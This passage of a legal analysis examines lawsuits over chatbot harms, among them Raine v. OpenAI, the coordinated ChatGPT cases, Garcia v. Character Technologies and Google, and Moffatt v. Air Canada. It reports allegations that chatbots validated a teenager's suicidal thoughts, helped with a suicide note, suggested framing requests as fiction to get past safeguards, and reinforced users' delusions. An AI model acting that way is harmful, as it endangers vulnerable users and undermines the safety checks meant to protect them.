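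Plaintiffs use what OpenAI detected to help show that the harm was foreseeable, and what it could have done in response to help show that a cheap precaution was available. But a company can store a message without knowing what it means. Its software may flag a conversation that no employee reads, and courts have not settled whether a company "knows" what only its classifier has detected.

### Raine v. OpenAI

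Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), calls it the first wrongful death suit against the company. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) contains strict liability and negligence claims over design and warnings. It also contains a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state later used over the Hugging Face attack. The parents are also suing for their own loss and, through a survival action, for losses Adam could have claimed.

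In their design claim, the parents allege that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They allege that it later gave him information about methods and offered to help write a note. According to a summary of the complaint by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, they also allege a motive. They say OpenAI knew that emotional reliance would help it dominate the market, and that its valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion after it released GPT-4o. The rise is weak evidence of that motive, since investors had many other reasons to like OpenAI.

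A jury applying the consumer-expectation test might need little more than the transcripts. Under the risk-utility test, the parents would have to show that OpenAI could reasonably have used a safer design. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that OpenAI already had technology to stop dangerous conversations, and used it to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm. The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could have stopped such conversations, but weaker evidence that it should have, because abruptly cutting off a suicidal teenager might do harm and refusing to reproduce a song does not.

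OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update shows that a company can quickly change how a hosted model behaves while people are using it. Adam had died about two weeks before that update, so it is not evidence about his own conversations.

The warning claim is that OpenAI did not tell users and parents about these dangers. The parents have to show that a warning would have made a difference, perhaps because they would have supervised Adam's use or stopped it. An on-screen notice might not have helped Adam much once he relied on the chatbot.

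The allegations about detection are the most specific. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. Some of ChatGPT's mentions presumably came in messages urging him to get help. The stronger evidence is that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, some with more than 90% confidence. If that is right, OpenAI can't easily argue that the danger was undetectable, though it could still argue that no person had seen it.

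### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. Adam had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people around him and been ignored (Insurance Journal, 2025). Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing".

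Prior risk does not settle causation. Negligence law in California asks whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* traces this test to the state Supreme Court's decision in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). A substantial factor need not be the only cause, but conduct normally doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. Adam's history therefore helps OpenAI if it shows that he would have died regardless. It helps much less if it shows only that he was easier to influence, because a negligent defendant is generally liable even when the victim was unusually vulnerable.

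In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court said that a negligent defendant is not liable for a suicide if the person could still understand and control the decision to die, but can be liable if the negligence produced an uncontrollable impulse. This rule could be a serious obstacle for the Raines unless they prove intentional wrongdoing, because long, articulate conversations with ChatGPT may look like evidence of control.

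The hundred referrals to help complicate both sides' cases. They contradict any claim that the chatbot only encouraged Adam, and a jury might find them a reasonable safeguard. They also mean that the system detected a crisis more than a hundred times and continued the conversation. It allegedly went on to help with his suicide note, which makes the referrals seem a weaker safeguard.

OpenAI also blames Adam's conduct. PC Gamer quotes the company's claim that the harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". American defendants often list every possible defence in an answer, so the wording may be less considered than it looks. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says he broke terms that required parental permission and prohibited both use for self-harm and bypassing safety measures.

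In California, misuse is a complete defence to product liability only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI wrote a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm and trained a classifier to detect it, so it foresaw this use. Its rule against bypassing safeguards might have helped its defence more. But the parents allege that ChatGPT itself suggested one way to bypass them, which was to present a request as fiction, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*.

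Misuse could still reduce the damages. California juries divide fault by percentage, even in strict product liability, and a dead person's share of the fault reduces what the family receives. But a jury would have to compare Adam's conduct with that of a reasonable 16-year-old rather than an adult. A rule requiring parental permission does little to protect children if the company doesn't check for it. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls, including alerts when it determines that a teenager may be in distress.

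### The coordinated cases

Many similar suits followed. The Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, combined twelve cases into one proceeding in San Francisco, called JCCP 5431 or the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. One judge manages the evidence and legal arguments that the cases share, but each plaintiff still has to prove what happened to a particular person. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The judge who ordered coordination paused all twelve cases until the proceeding had its own trial judge. That delay may explain the Raines' opposition, since they had sued months before most of the other plaintiffs.

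Five of the eight cases in the original petition involve deaths, and only two concern minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The plaintiffs in four cases also rely on negligence per se, which treats the breach of a safety statute as carelessness. They cite the California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. The requirement that the act be deliberate makes this argument difficult, because a model's words may look deliberate even if nobody at the company intended to encourage suicide.

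Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August and that Microsoft is also a defendant. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). These orders settle who leads the cases and where they are heard, but leave open whether OpenAI is liable.

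A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service outside product liability law. Ayanian thinks courts may well agree with OpenAI, but the 1984 California decision he cites was about sales tax on programs supplied on punch cards, which are very different from a chatbot that talks to children. The classification will also affect what evidence the jury hears. In California, plaintiffs generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove negligence, but the state Supreme Court allowed such evidence for strict product liability in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The Raines could therefore use OpenAI's new parental controls to prove a defective design only if ChatGPT counts as a product.

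One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, after OpenAI had announced those controls. His father, Charbel, alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. He says in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A classifier trained to detect a crisis could easily classify that as homework. But Mathias later asked directly whether he should kill himself, and the suit alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. To call for help, OpenAI would have needed to know where he was and whom to contact there.

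### When the user harms someone else

On 5 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o, which allegedly reinforced his belief that family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. A bank acting for Adams's estate sued in state court, where the case joined JCCP 5431, and Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court about three weeks later, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

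OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the Soelberg case because of the state proceeding. He refused on 13 April 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, and that those may differ between self-harm and violence towards others. The ruling was about which court should hear the case, but the distinction also bears on liability, because a company might know that its chatbot can deepen a user's despair without knowing that it can make a user dangerous to other people.

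OpenAI's product could harm Adams without her ever accepting the company's terms, so the misuse defence has less moral force against her estate. California has let bystanders sue over defective products since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), in which a defective car crossed into oncoming traffic. Negligence is harder for her estate to establish because the law generally imposes no duty to control other people.

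OpenAI makes that kind of argument in a federal lawsuit in Florida. A woman is suing the company over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI moved to dismiss the case in September 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack.

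On a motion to dismiss, the judge normally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so OpenAI's denial of knowledge succeeds only if the plaintiff has not alleged enough to suggest that the company knew or should have known. Its denial of a duty could defeat a failure-to-warn claim even if it did know. Neither argument fully answers an allegation that the chatbot encouraged the attack, because that would be a claim that OpenAI helped to create the danger, as the radio station did in *Weirum*. Florida law is fairly generous to such claims. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), the state's Supreme Court based duty on whether the defendant's conduct created a foreseeable zone of risk. But the plaintiff would still have to prove that the chatbot's words contributed to the shooting, and did more than respond to a man who had already decided to attack.

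### Tarasoff and the special relationship

If OpenAI did not create the danger, it generally had no duty to control the user. A bystander who hears a stranger plan a murder and says nothing is not usually liable. The main exception is a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the victim. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that foreseeability alone can't replace that relationship when the defendant did not create the risk. So the 377 flags in *Raine*, or their equivalent in a shooting case, would not by themselves create a duty.

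The most famous example of a special relationship comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at the university's hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her. The California Supreme Court held that when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient seriously endangers someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the potential victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

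Courts and legislators have since narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and did so within a day of his release. The California court found no duty to warn anyone because he had not identified a victim. California later passed a statute limiting therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable person. A Florida appeal court refused to adopt *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), although the state now requires psychiatrists to report certain specific threats to the police.

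People confide in ChatGPT as they might in a therapist, and Soelberg's estate accuses OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence. But a therapist agrees to treat a particular patient, is trained to judge danger and may see a few dozen people a week. OpenAI has no such agreement or training, and it has hundreds of millions of users, most of whom want help with an email or some code. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. If regular counselling by someone who knew the man did not create that duty, a chatbot subscription probably doesn't either. The plaintiffs' best argument for distinguishing their cases from *Nally* is that they allege that ChatGPT made things worse, not just that it failed to refer anyone.

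### Does monitoring create a duty?

Negligent undertaking, one of the claims in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), is another way to get from monitoring to a duty. Someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it badly, even if they had no obligation to help. But the plaintiff usually has to show that the attempt increased the danger or that somebody relied on it. A classifier that silently flags a message and leads to no action has neither effect. OpenAI's public promises about safety might establish reliance, at least for parents who read them.

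The facts are stronger in a stalking case, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). A San Francisco woman alleges that GPT-4o convinced her former boyfriend that he had cured sleep apnoea and that powerful people were after him. He used it to produce dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her, one of which gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. In August 2025 an automated system allegedly flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and closed his account. A human reviewer then decided this was a mistake, and OpenAI restored the account. Doe reported him in November. She says OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", promised appropriate action and did nothing.

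Doe had not seen the user's chat logs when she sued, and inferred much of this from reports and emails he had sent. OpenAI gave a different version, saying it suspended him on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. On 13 April a judge ordered OpenAI, as an emergency measure, to keep the account blocked and give Doe's lawyers the logs. The judge did not find that OpenAI had owed her a duty.

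Still, her claim relies much less on an analogy with therapists. She accuses OpenAI of negligent entrustment, the claim usually made against someone who lends a car to an obviously drunk driver. OpenAI had closed the account and chose to reopen it. Her report identified a victim, and OpenAI's alleged promise could have led her to rely on the company instead of taking other steps. Retained control matters a great deal here because the company was continually deciding whether to keep serving a man it had been told was dangerous.

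The suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, fall somewhere in between. According to the claims Michigan Public (2026) describes, OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the police. Edelson PC, which represents the families, says that OpenAI has acknowledged not alerting the police and that Altman apologised. The shooter allegedly opened a second account and carried on. Plaintiffs in further suits in September alleged that public relations officials had overruled the safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this version of its decision-making, as OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports.

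If the families can prove that trained staff had looked and wanted to act, the company can no longer argue that nobody knew. But *Thompson* would still be a problem for the families if California law applies to deaths in Canada, because a general plan for gun violence may not identify a victim. The case for a duty seems strongest after someone at the company has judged a threat serious or a named victim has asked for help, and weakest when there is only a classifier score, one among millions, that nobody has looked at.

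### Privacy, false alarms and the incentive not to look

People tell ChatGPT things they would not tell a relative, and a duty to act on threats gives OpenAI a reason to read more of their conversations. Some users already object to this kind of review. In September 2026 two of them filed a proposed class action, which alleges that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* summarises the suit). OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to Briefly. That choice is defensible, but privacy is a weaker reason for leaving an account open, because closing it discloses nothing to anyone.

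False alarms are probably the bigger problem. The plaintiffs' lawyers cited OpenAI's figure of over 700 million weekly users in their petition for coordination. Suppose that one user in a million is planning serious violence in a given week, and that a classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These rates are invented and generous to the classifier. It would find 693 of the 700 dangerous users and flag about 700,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in a thousand would be correct. Sending police to everyone flagged would be absurd, and dangerous for some people in a mental health crisis.

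The judges in *Tarasoff* faced a smaller version of this objection. The majority held that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. Justice William Clark, dissenting, predicted that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that violence would increase. The economist Griffin Edwards later compared states with different rules and estimated, in a 2014 article, that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%. His estimate gives Clark's prediction some support, though one comparison of state laws can't settle the matter and chatbot users may not react as patients do.

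A duty of reasonable care would not require OpenAI to report every flag to the police. OpenAI could have people review the most serious flags, stop the model from helping with an apparent plan, and report only specific and credible threats outside the company. Human review costs money and intrudes on privacy, but limiting it to the most serious flags keeps the number of cases manageable.

Another objection is that a duty triggered by knowledge gives a developer a reason not to look. A company could switch off its classifiers or keep no logs, and then truthfully say that it knew nothing. *Tarasoff* partly guards against this because its duty also applies when a therapist should have determined that a patient was dangerous. Product liability might also help, because a jury could treat the absence of monitoring as a design defect. But a "should have known" standard pushes the company to read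 more conversations, which makes the privacy objection worse. No rule removes both problems, but a sensible compromise may be to require automated screening for the gravest dangers, allow human reading only after a serious flag, and judge the company more strictly once a person has seen the threat.

### The state suits

State attorneys general have mostly avoided the question of whether OpenAI owed a duty to a particular victim. Florida sued the company on 1 June 2026 for deceptive practices and public nuisance, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. On 14 October eight more states sued separately: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the eight complaints, which have the same lawyers. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety,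 particularly to parents, while its products encouraged violence, suicide and delusions. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

The states are making claims about misleading promises, as California does in its suit over the Hugging Face attack, so they do not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any one death. These claims may also be easier to win than *Raine*, but they have the same weakness as California's because they depend on what the company chose to promise. Nine state courts are now due to consider many of the same claims, alongside the private suits in San Francisco, and the courts do not have to agree.

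## An app maker and its technology supplier: Garcia v. Character Technologies and Google

In the ChatGPT cases, OpenAI both trained the model and ran the app. Megan Garcia sued both an app maker and its technology supplier over the death of her son. The app maker was Character Technologies, the start-up that made and ran the chatbot app Character.AI, and she sued its two founders as well. The supplier was Google, which had employed the founders and later provided the start-up with computing power.

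Character.AI users talk to "characters", many of which imitate celebrities or fictional people. Users can also create their own. Sewell Setzer III downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14. According to the complaint, he became dependent on it within a couple of months, gave up basketball, and had romantic and sexual conversations with characters from *Game of Thrones*. His parents sent him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with one of the characters.

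Garcia sued in a Florida federal court that October. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to Tech Policy Press. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let all her claims proceed except the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) concerns only the pleadings, and no court ever tested Garcia's allegations against evidence.

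### The rulings on the app

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and so outside product liability law. Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from its defects, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia could therefore complain that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and had characters with human mannerisms. She had much less basis for a strict liability claim over the characters' remarks about suicide. Conway drew on an earlier Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver said the Lyft app had distracted the driver. The court in that case treated the app as a product because the man's claim wasn't about any idea the app conveyed.

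The line between design and content is harder to draw for a chatbot than for a taxi app. A missing age check is plainly a design choice, but a character that says "uhm" to seem nervous does so in words, and a model's tendency to flatter people shows up only in its text. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design defects. Taken literally, that reasoning would turn almost any complaint about content into one about design. An article on Lawfare proposes avoiding the problem by treating AI as a product because of the scale of harm it can cause. The scale of possible harm is a good reason to regulate AI, but it is an odd test of whether something is a product.

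On negligence, the defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Garcia conceded that they never had physical custody of him, and Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for basing a duty on control over the app instead. But Conway found a duty under Florida's zone-of-risk rule from *McCain*, because the defendants allegedly knew the dangers and released the app anyway. If other Florida judges agree, plaintiffs there who can show that the company itself created the danger won't need to compare chatbots with therapists.

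Under the Florida cases Conway cited, the defendant must also have been in a position to control the risk. Character Technologies clearly was, since it released the app and could change it at any time. But Conway discussed the defendants as a group and did not explain what control Google had. Garcia alleged that Google had access to users' data, including Sewell's. Conway accepted this allegation for a separate claim about unjust profits, but noted that the evidence might disprove it.

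The defendants' most ambitious argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim, because the characters' output was speech that users had a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of its young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared Character.AI with video games and social media, which have First Amendment protection, without explaining what made the output similar. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas. Conway also cited *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence raised the question of whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company hands a decision to a language model.

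So Conway left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the free-speech organisation FIRE calls her analysis cursory. The law professor Eric Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the heartbreaking facts and the unfamiliar technology confused her. The critics have a point, because users read the output as meaning something, and the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. But even if the defendants had won on this point, the case might have continued. A later court could decide that a character's words are speech and still allow a claim that the company should have checked its users' ages.

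### How Garcia tied Google to the app

Before they started Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on a conversational model called LaMDA. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into the model's words. Garcia alleges that Google nonetheless encouraged them to keep developing the technology, that they began working on their start-up while still at Google, and that the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google". They left in November 2021. According to Garcia, they set up a separate company to get round Google's safety rules while protecting its brand.

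In May 2023 Google's cloud business began supplying Character Technologies with specialised AI chips, and Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed the start-up's model and rehired both founders and several other important employees.

Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that Google had knowingly aided the app's development and now held licensing rights to the technology. The licence is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it let Google use the start-up's model rather than giving the start-up use of Google's, and it came five months after Sewell died. The deal may show how close the two companies were, but it can't have contributed to his death. The people, technology and chips that allegedly went from Google to the start-up before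 he died matter much more.

Google's spokesperson, José Castañeda, replied that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it" (Brittain, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*).

### The component-supplier rule

Courts have long had to decide when companies that supply parts are liable for harm caused by the finished product. Reed and colleagues mention that other scholars have compared the chain of businesses behind an AI system to a manufacturer's supply chain. The standard American rule for suppliers is section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which a Florida appeal court had already applied.

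Under that rule, a supplier is liable if its component was itself defective, like a boiler valve that leaves the factory cracked, and the defect caused the harm. A supplier is liable for a sound component only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and the defect caused the harm. A valve maker might be liable on this basis if it helped a boiler company choose and position a valve that can't withstand the pressure. A valve maker that only sells the company a good valve is not liable for a bad boiler. Otherwise, as the *Restatement*'s commentary explains, suppliers would have to check the designs of customers who know far more about their own products.

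Conway accepted part of Google's defence. Google had not supplied a component if Garcia meant only that the start-up had used technology similar to what Google had published. This limit should protect companies and universities that publish AI research. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and development, and that was enough for the claim to proceed at this stage.

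Conway based substantial participation on the chips and cloud services, without which, according to Garcia, the app "wouldn't be a product". This may be the weakest part of the ruling. Every chatbot needs computers, but supplying them doesn't normally give a company any say in how the chatbot interacts with children. Conway contrasted Google with a company that had worked with the carmaker Saturn on the design of its seats. An earlier court had not considered that work substantial participation, though the company seems to have been at least as involved in designing the car as a cloud supplier is in designing a chatbot. Under the *Restatement*'s commentary, technical services or advice about a component are also not enough by themselves.

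Garcia's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, called it historic that Google could be liable "for supplying the digital infrastructure", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. If supplying infrastructure were enough for liability, any cloud company that tailored its service to a chatbot start-up might count as a component maker. Proof that Google's engineers had helped adapt a model for the app would have made a much stronger case against Google.

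The alleged defect was the characters' human-like manner, and the two companies may have contributed different parts of it. Google had trained LaMDA on human dialogue to hold open-ended conversations. Character Technologies' app showed typing dots while a character "wrote" and had characters who described themselves as therapists. A jury would have had to decide which of these mattered to Sewell.

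### Knowing assistance

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires that the defendant actually knew of someone else's wrong and substantially assisted it. It is not enough that the defendant should have known. Conway thought Google's internal research into the dangers of LaMDA could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

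The judge distinguished Google's alleged assistance to Character Technologies from Twitter's conduct in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack by ISIS. ISIS had used Twitter on the same terms as everyone else, whereas Google allegedly tailored its services to the start-up's needs.

Her inference about knowledge was generous to Garcia. Google's staff had studied a model that Google decided not to release, but Character.AI was another company's app, and Google may not have known how it handled age checks or therapist characters. The inference also supports Ramakrishnan's worry about discouraging research into risks, because the studies that made Google cautious about releasing its own model became the main evidence that it had knowingly helped with Character.AI's release.

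### A base model supplied for many uses

Google allegedly had unusually close ties with one customer. More often, a developer supplies the same base model to thousands of businesses and knows little about most of them. Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris, uses the law on suppliers of components and raw materials to work out who should be liable in such chains. Her article in the Journal of Tort Law, *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), identifies several factors for courts to consider:

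- the relative expertise of the companies involved;
- the stage at which it would be most efficient to take safety measures;
- the context in which someone deploys the system;
- whether the component supplier should foresee the specific use and its risks;
- how far each company participated in the outcome that caused the harm.

Suppose a customer uses the base model to build a companion app that becomes popular with teenagers, and a user comes to harm much as Sewell allegedly did. The developer probably knows more about how the model behaves in long, emotional conversations, but the app company knows how young its users are. If the model tends to encourage despair, the developer can correct this once for all its customers, while thousands of app companies would each have to work around it. Checking ages is more efficient in the app, because most of the developer's other customers won't need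 it.

The developer should also foresee companion apps in general, because they are a common use of these models. It may have no reason to know about this one unless the customer described it or the requests to its servers made it obvious. The developer participated very little in the design if it only sold access on standard terms, but a great deal if its engineers helped write the companion's personality. The factors therefore suggest dividing responsibility by the kind of failure, with the developer answering for dangerous tendencies that could appear in many apps and the app company for its choice of audience, personality and age checks.

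Garcia's case has factors both for and against holding Google responsible. Google allegedly knew exactly what its customer was building and helped it for a long time. But component suppliers can usually leave expert customers to judge the safety of their own products, and few customers were more expert than the two men who had worked on LaMDA. They presumably understood its dangers at least as well as the people at Google who supplied the chips.

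### Is a model like a screw or a chemical?

A developer might object that rules for screws and chemicals do not suit a general-purpose model. A buyer can test a screw against its specification, but a base model has no single intended use, so it is hard to call it defective without knowing who will use it. For example, the ability to imitate affection may be useful to a novelist but dangerous for a lonely 14-year-old.

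The best precedent for this developer may be a series of cases about Teflon. DuPont sold it to a company called Vitek, which used it in jaw implants that later broke up inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt and the patients sued DuPont, but in the 1990s American appeal courts repeatedly ruled for DuPont. Teflon was suitable for many uses, and Vitek had been responsible for deciding whether it was safe in a jaw.

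The objection is right that a versatile component is hard to call defective, but the rule can still apply to models. The *Restatement*'s commentary expressly covers components that work on their own and suit many purposes, such as a truck chassis. Other differences between a model and Teflon count against the developer. A base model may write nearly every word the user reads, while the app adds little more than instructions and a picture. DuPont couldn't alter its Teflon after selling it, but the developer of a hosted model can retrain it or cut off the customer.

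Some behaviour, such as encouraging a user's suicide, is also dangerous in almost any product, whether a homework helper, a sales assistant or a companion. If a base model readily encourages suicide, a court could reasonably call the component itself defective. The rule would still protect a developer that supplies a reasonably safe model to a customer who deliberately turns it into a possessive companion for children, because the customer made the product dangerous.

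The parties may not be able to prove which company's work caused a particular answer. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests a model from American pollution-cleanup law, under which each contributor is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. A companion report by Botero Arcila, published by Mozilla (2025), recommends starting with fault-based liability shared along the chain, with stricter rules in some cases, better access to evidence, and a lighter or reversed burden of proof. Garcia's experience supports the recommendation on access to evidence. Almost a year after suing, she told the senators that she still couldn't read her son's final messages, because Character Technologies had claimed them as trade secrets.

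### The settlement and the bankruptcy

No jury or appeal court decided whether Google had supplied a component. In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Duffy of CNN. The terms are not public, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. The court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other plaintiffs can cite Conway's reasoning, but no other judge has to follow it.

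Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company partly blamed its legal costs, but the app had never earned enough to pay for its computing. By August the company was losing $8–9 million a month, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports, citing 404 Media's account of the chief executive's court declaration.

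The same declaration describes how the company cut costs by further training open-weight models instead of developing its own. Someone harmed by a version of the app built on those models would have a harder case against the models' developer than Garcia had against Google. That developer may never have dealt with Character Technologies, so the plaintiff would probably have to prove that the model itself was defective.

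The company has since selected a buyer that bid more than $32 million for the app, and Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence and certain other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the buyer's bid is in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

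In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asks to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows. If the court agrees, people with claims over past harm would mostly have to compete with the old company's other creditors for the sale proceeds and whatever else it has left. They might recover only a fraction of what a jury would award, whereas Google could easily pay in full.

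## Businesses that build on another company's model: Air Canada's chatbot and the Kumma toy bear

Google's alleged ties to Character Technologies were unusually close. A business can normally start using another company's model within minutes by signing up online and accepting standard terms, without speaking to anyone at the developer. The business then decides what its product is for and who will use it. Customers who are harmed will usually blame the company whose name is on the product, and may not know that another company's model was involved.

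### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot described the airline's reduced fares for bereaved travellers, but wrongly said that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the correct policy, which did not allow claims after the journey. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for a partial refund within a week, without success. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link to the policy.

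Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which treated it as negligent misrepresentation in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Negligent misrepresentation is a careless false statement that causes a financial loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. This is one of the few areas where negligence law compensates purely financial loss. Because the airline was selling a service to a consumer, it owed Moffatt a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate.

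Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, because employers are generally liable for what their staff tell customers at work.

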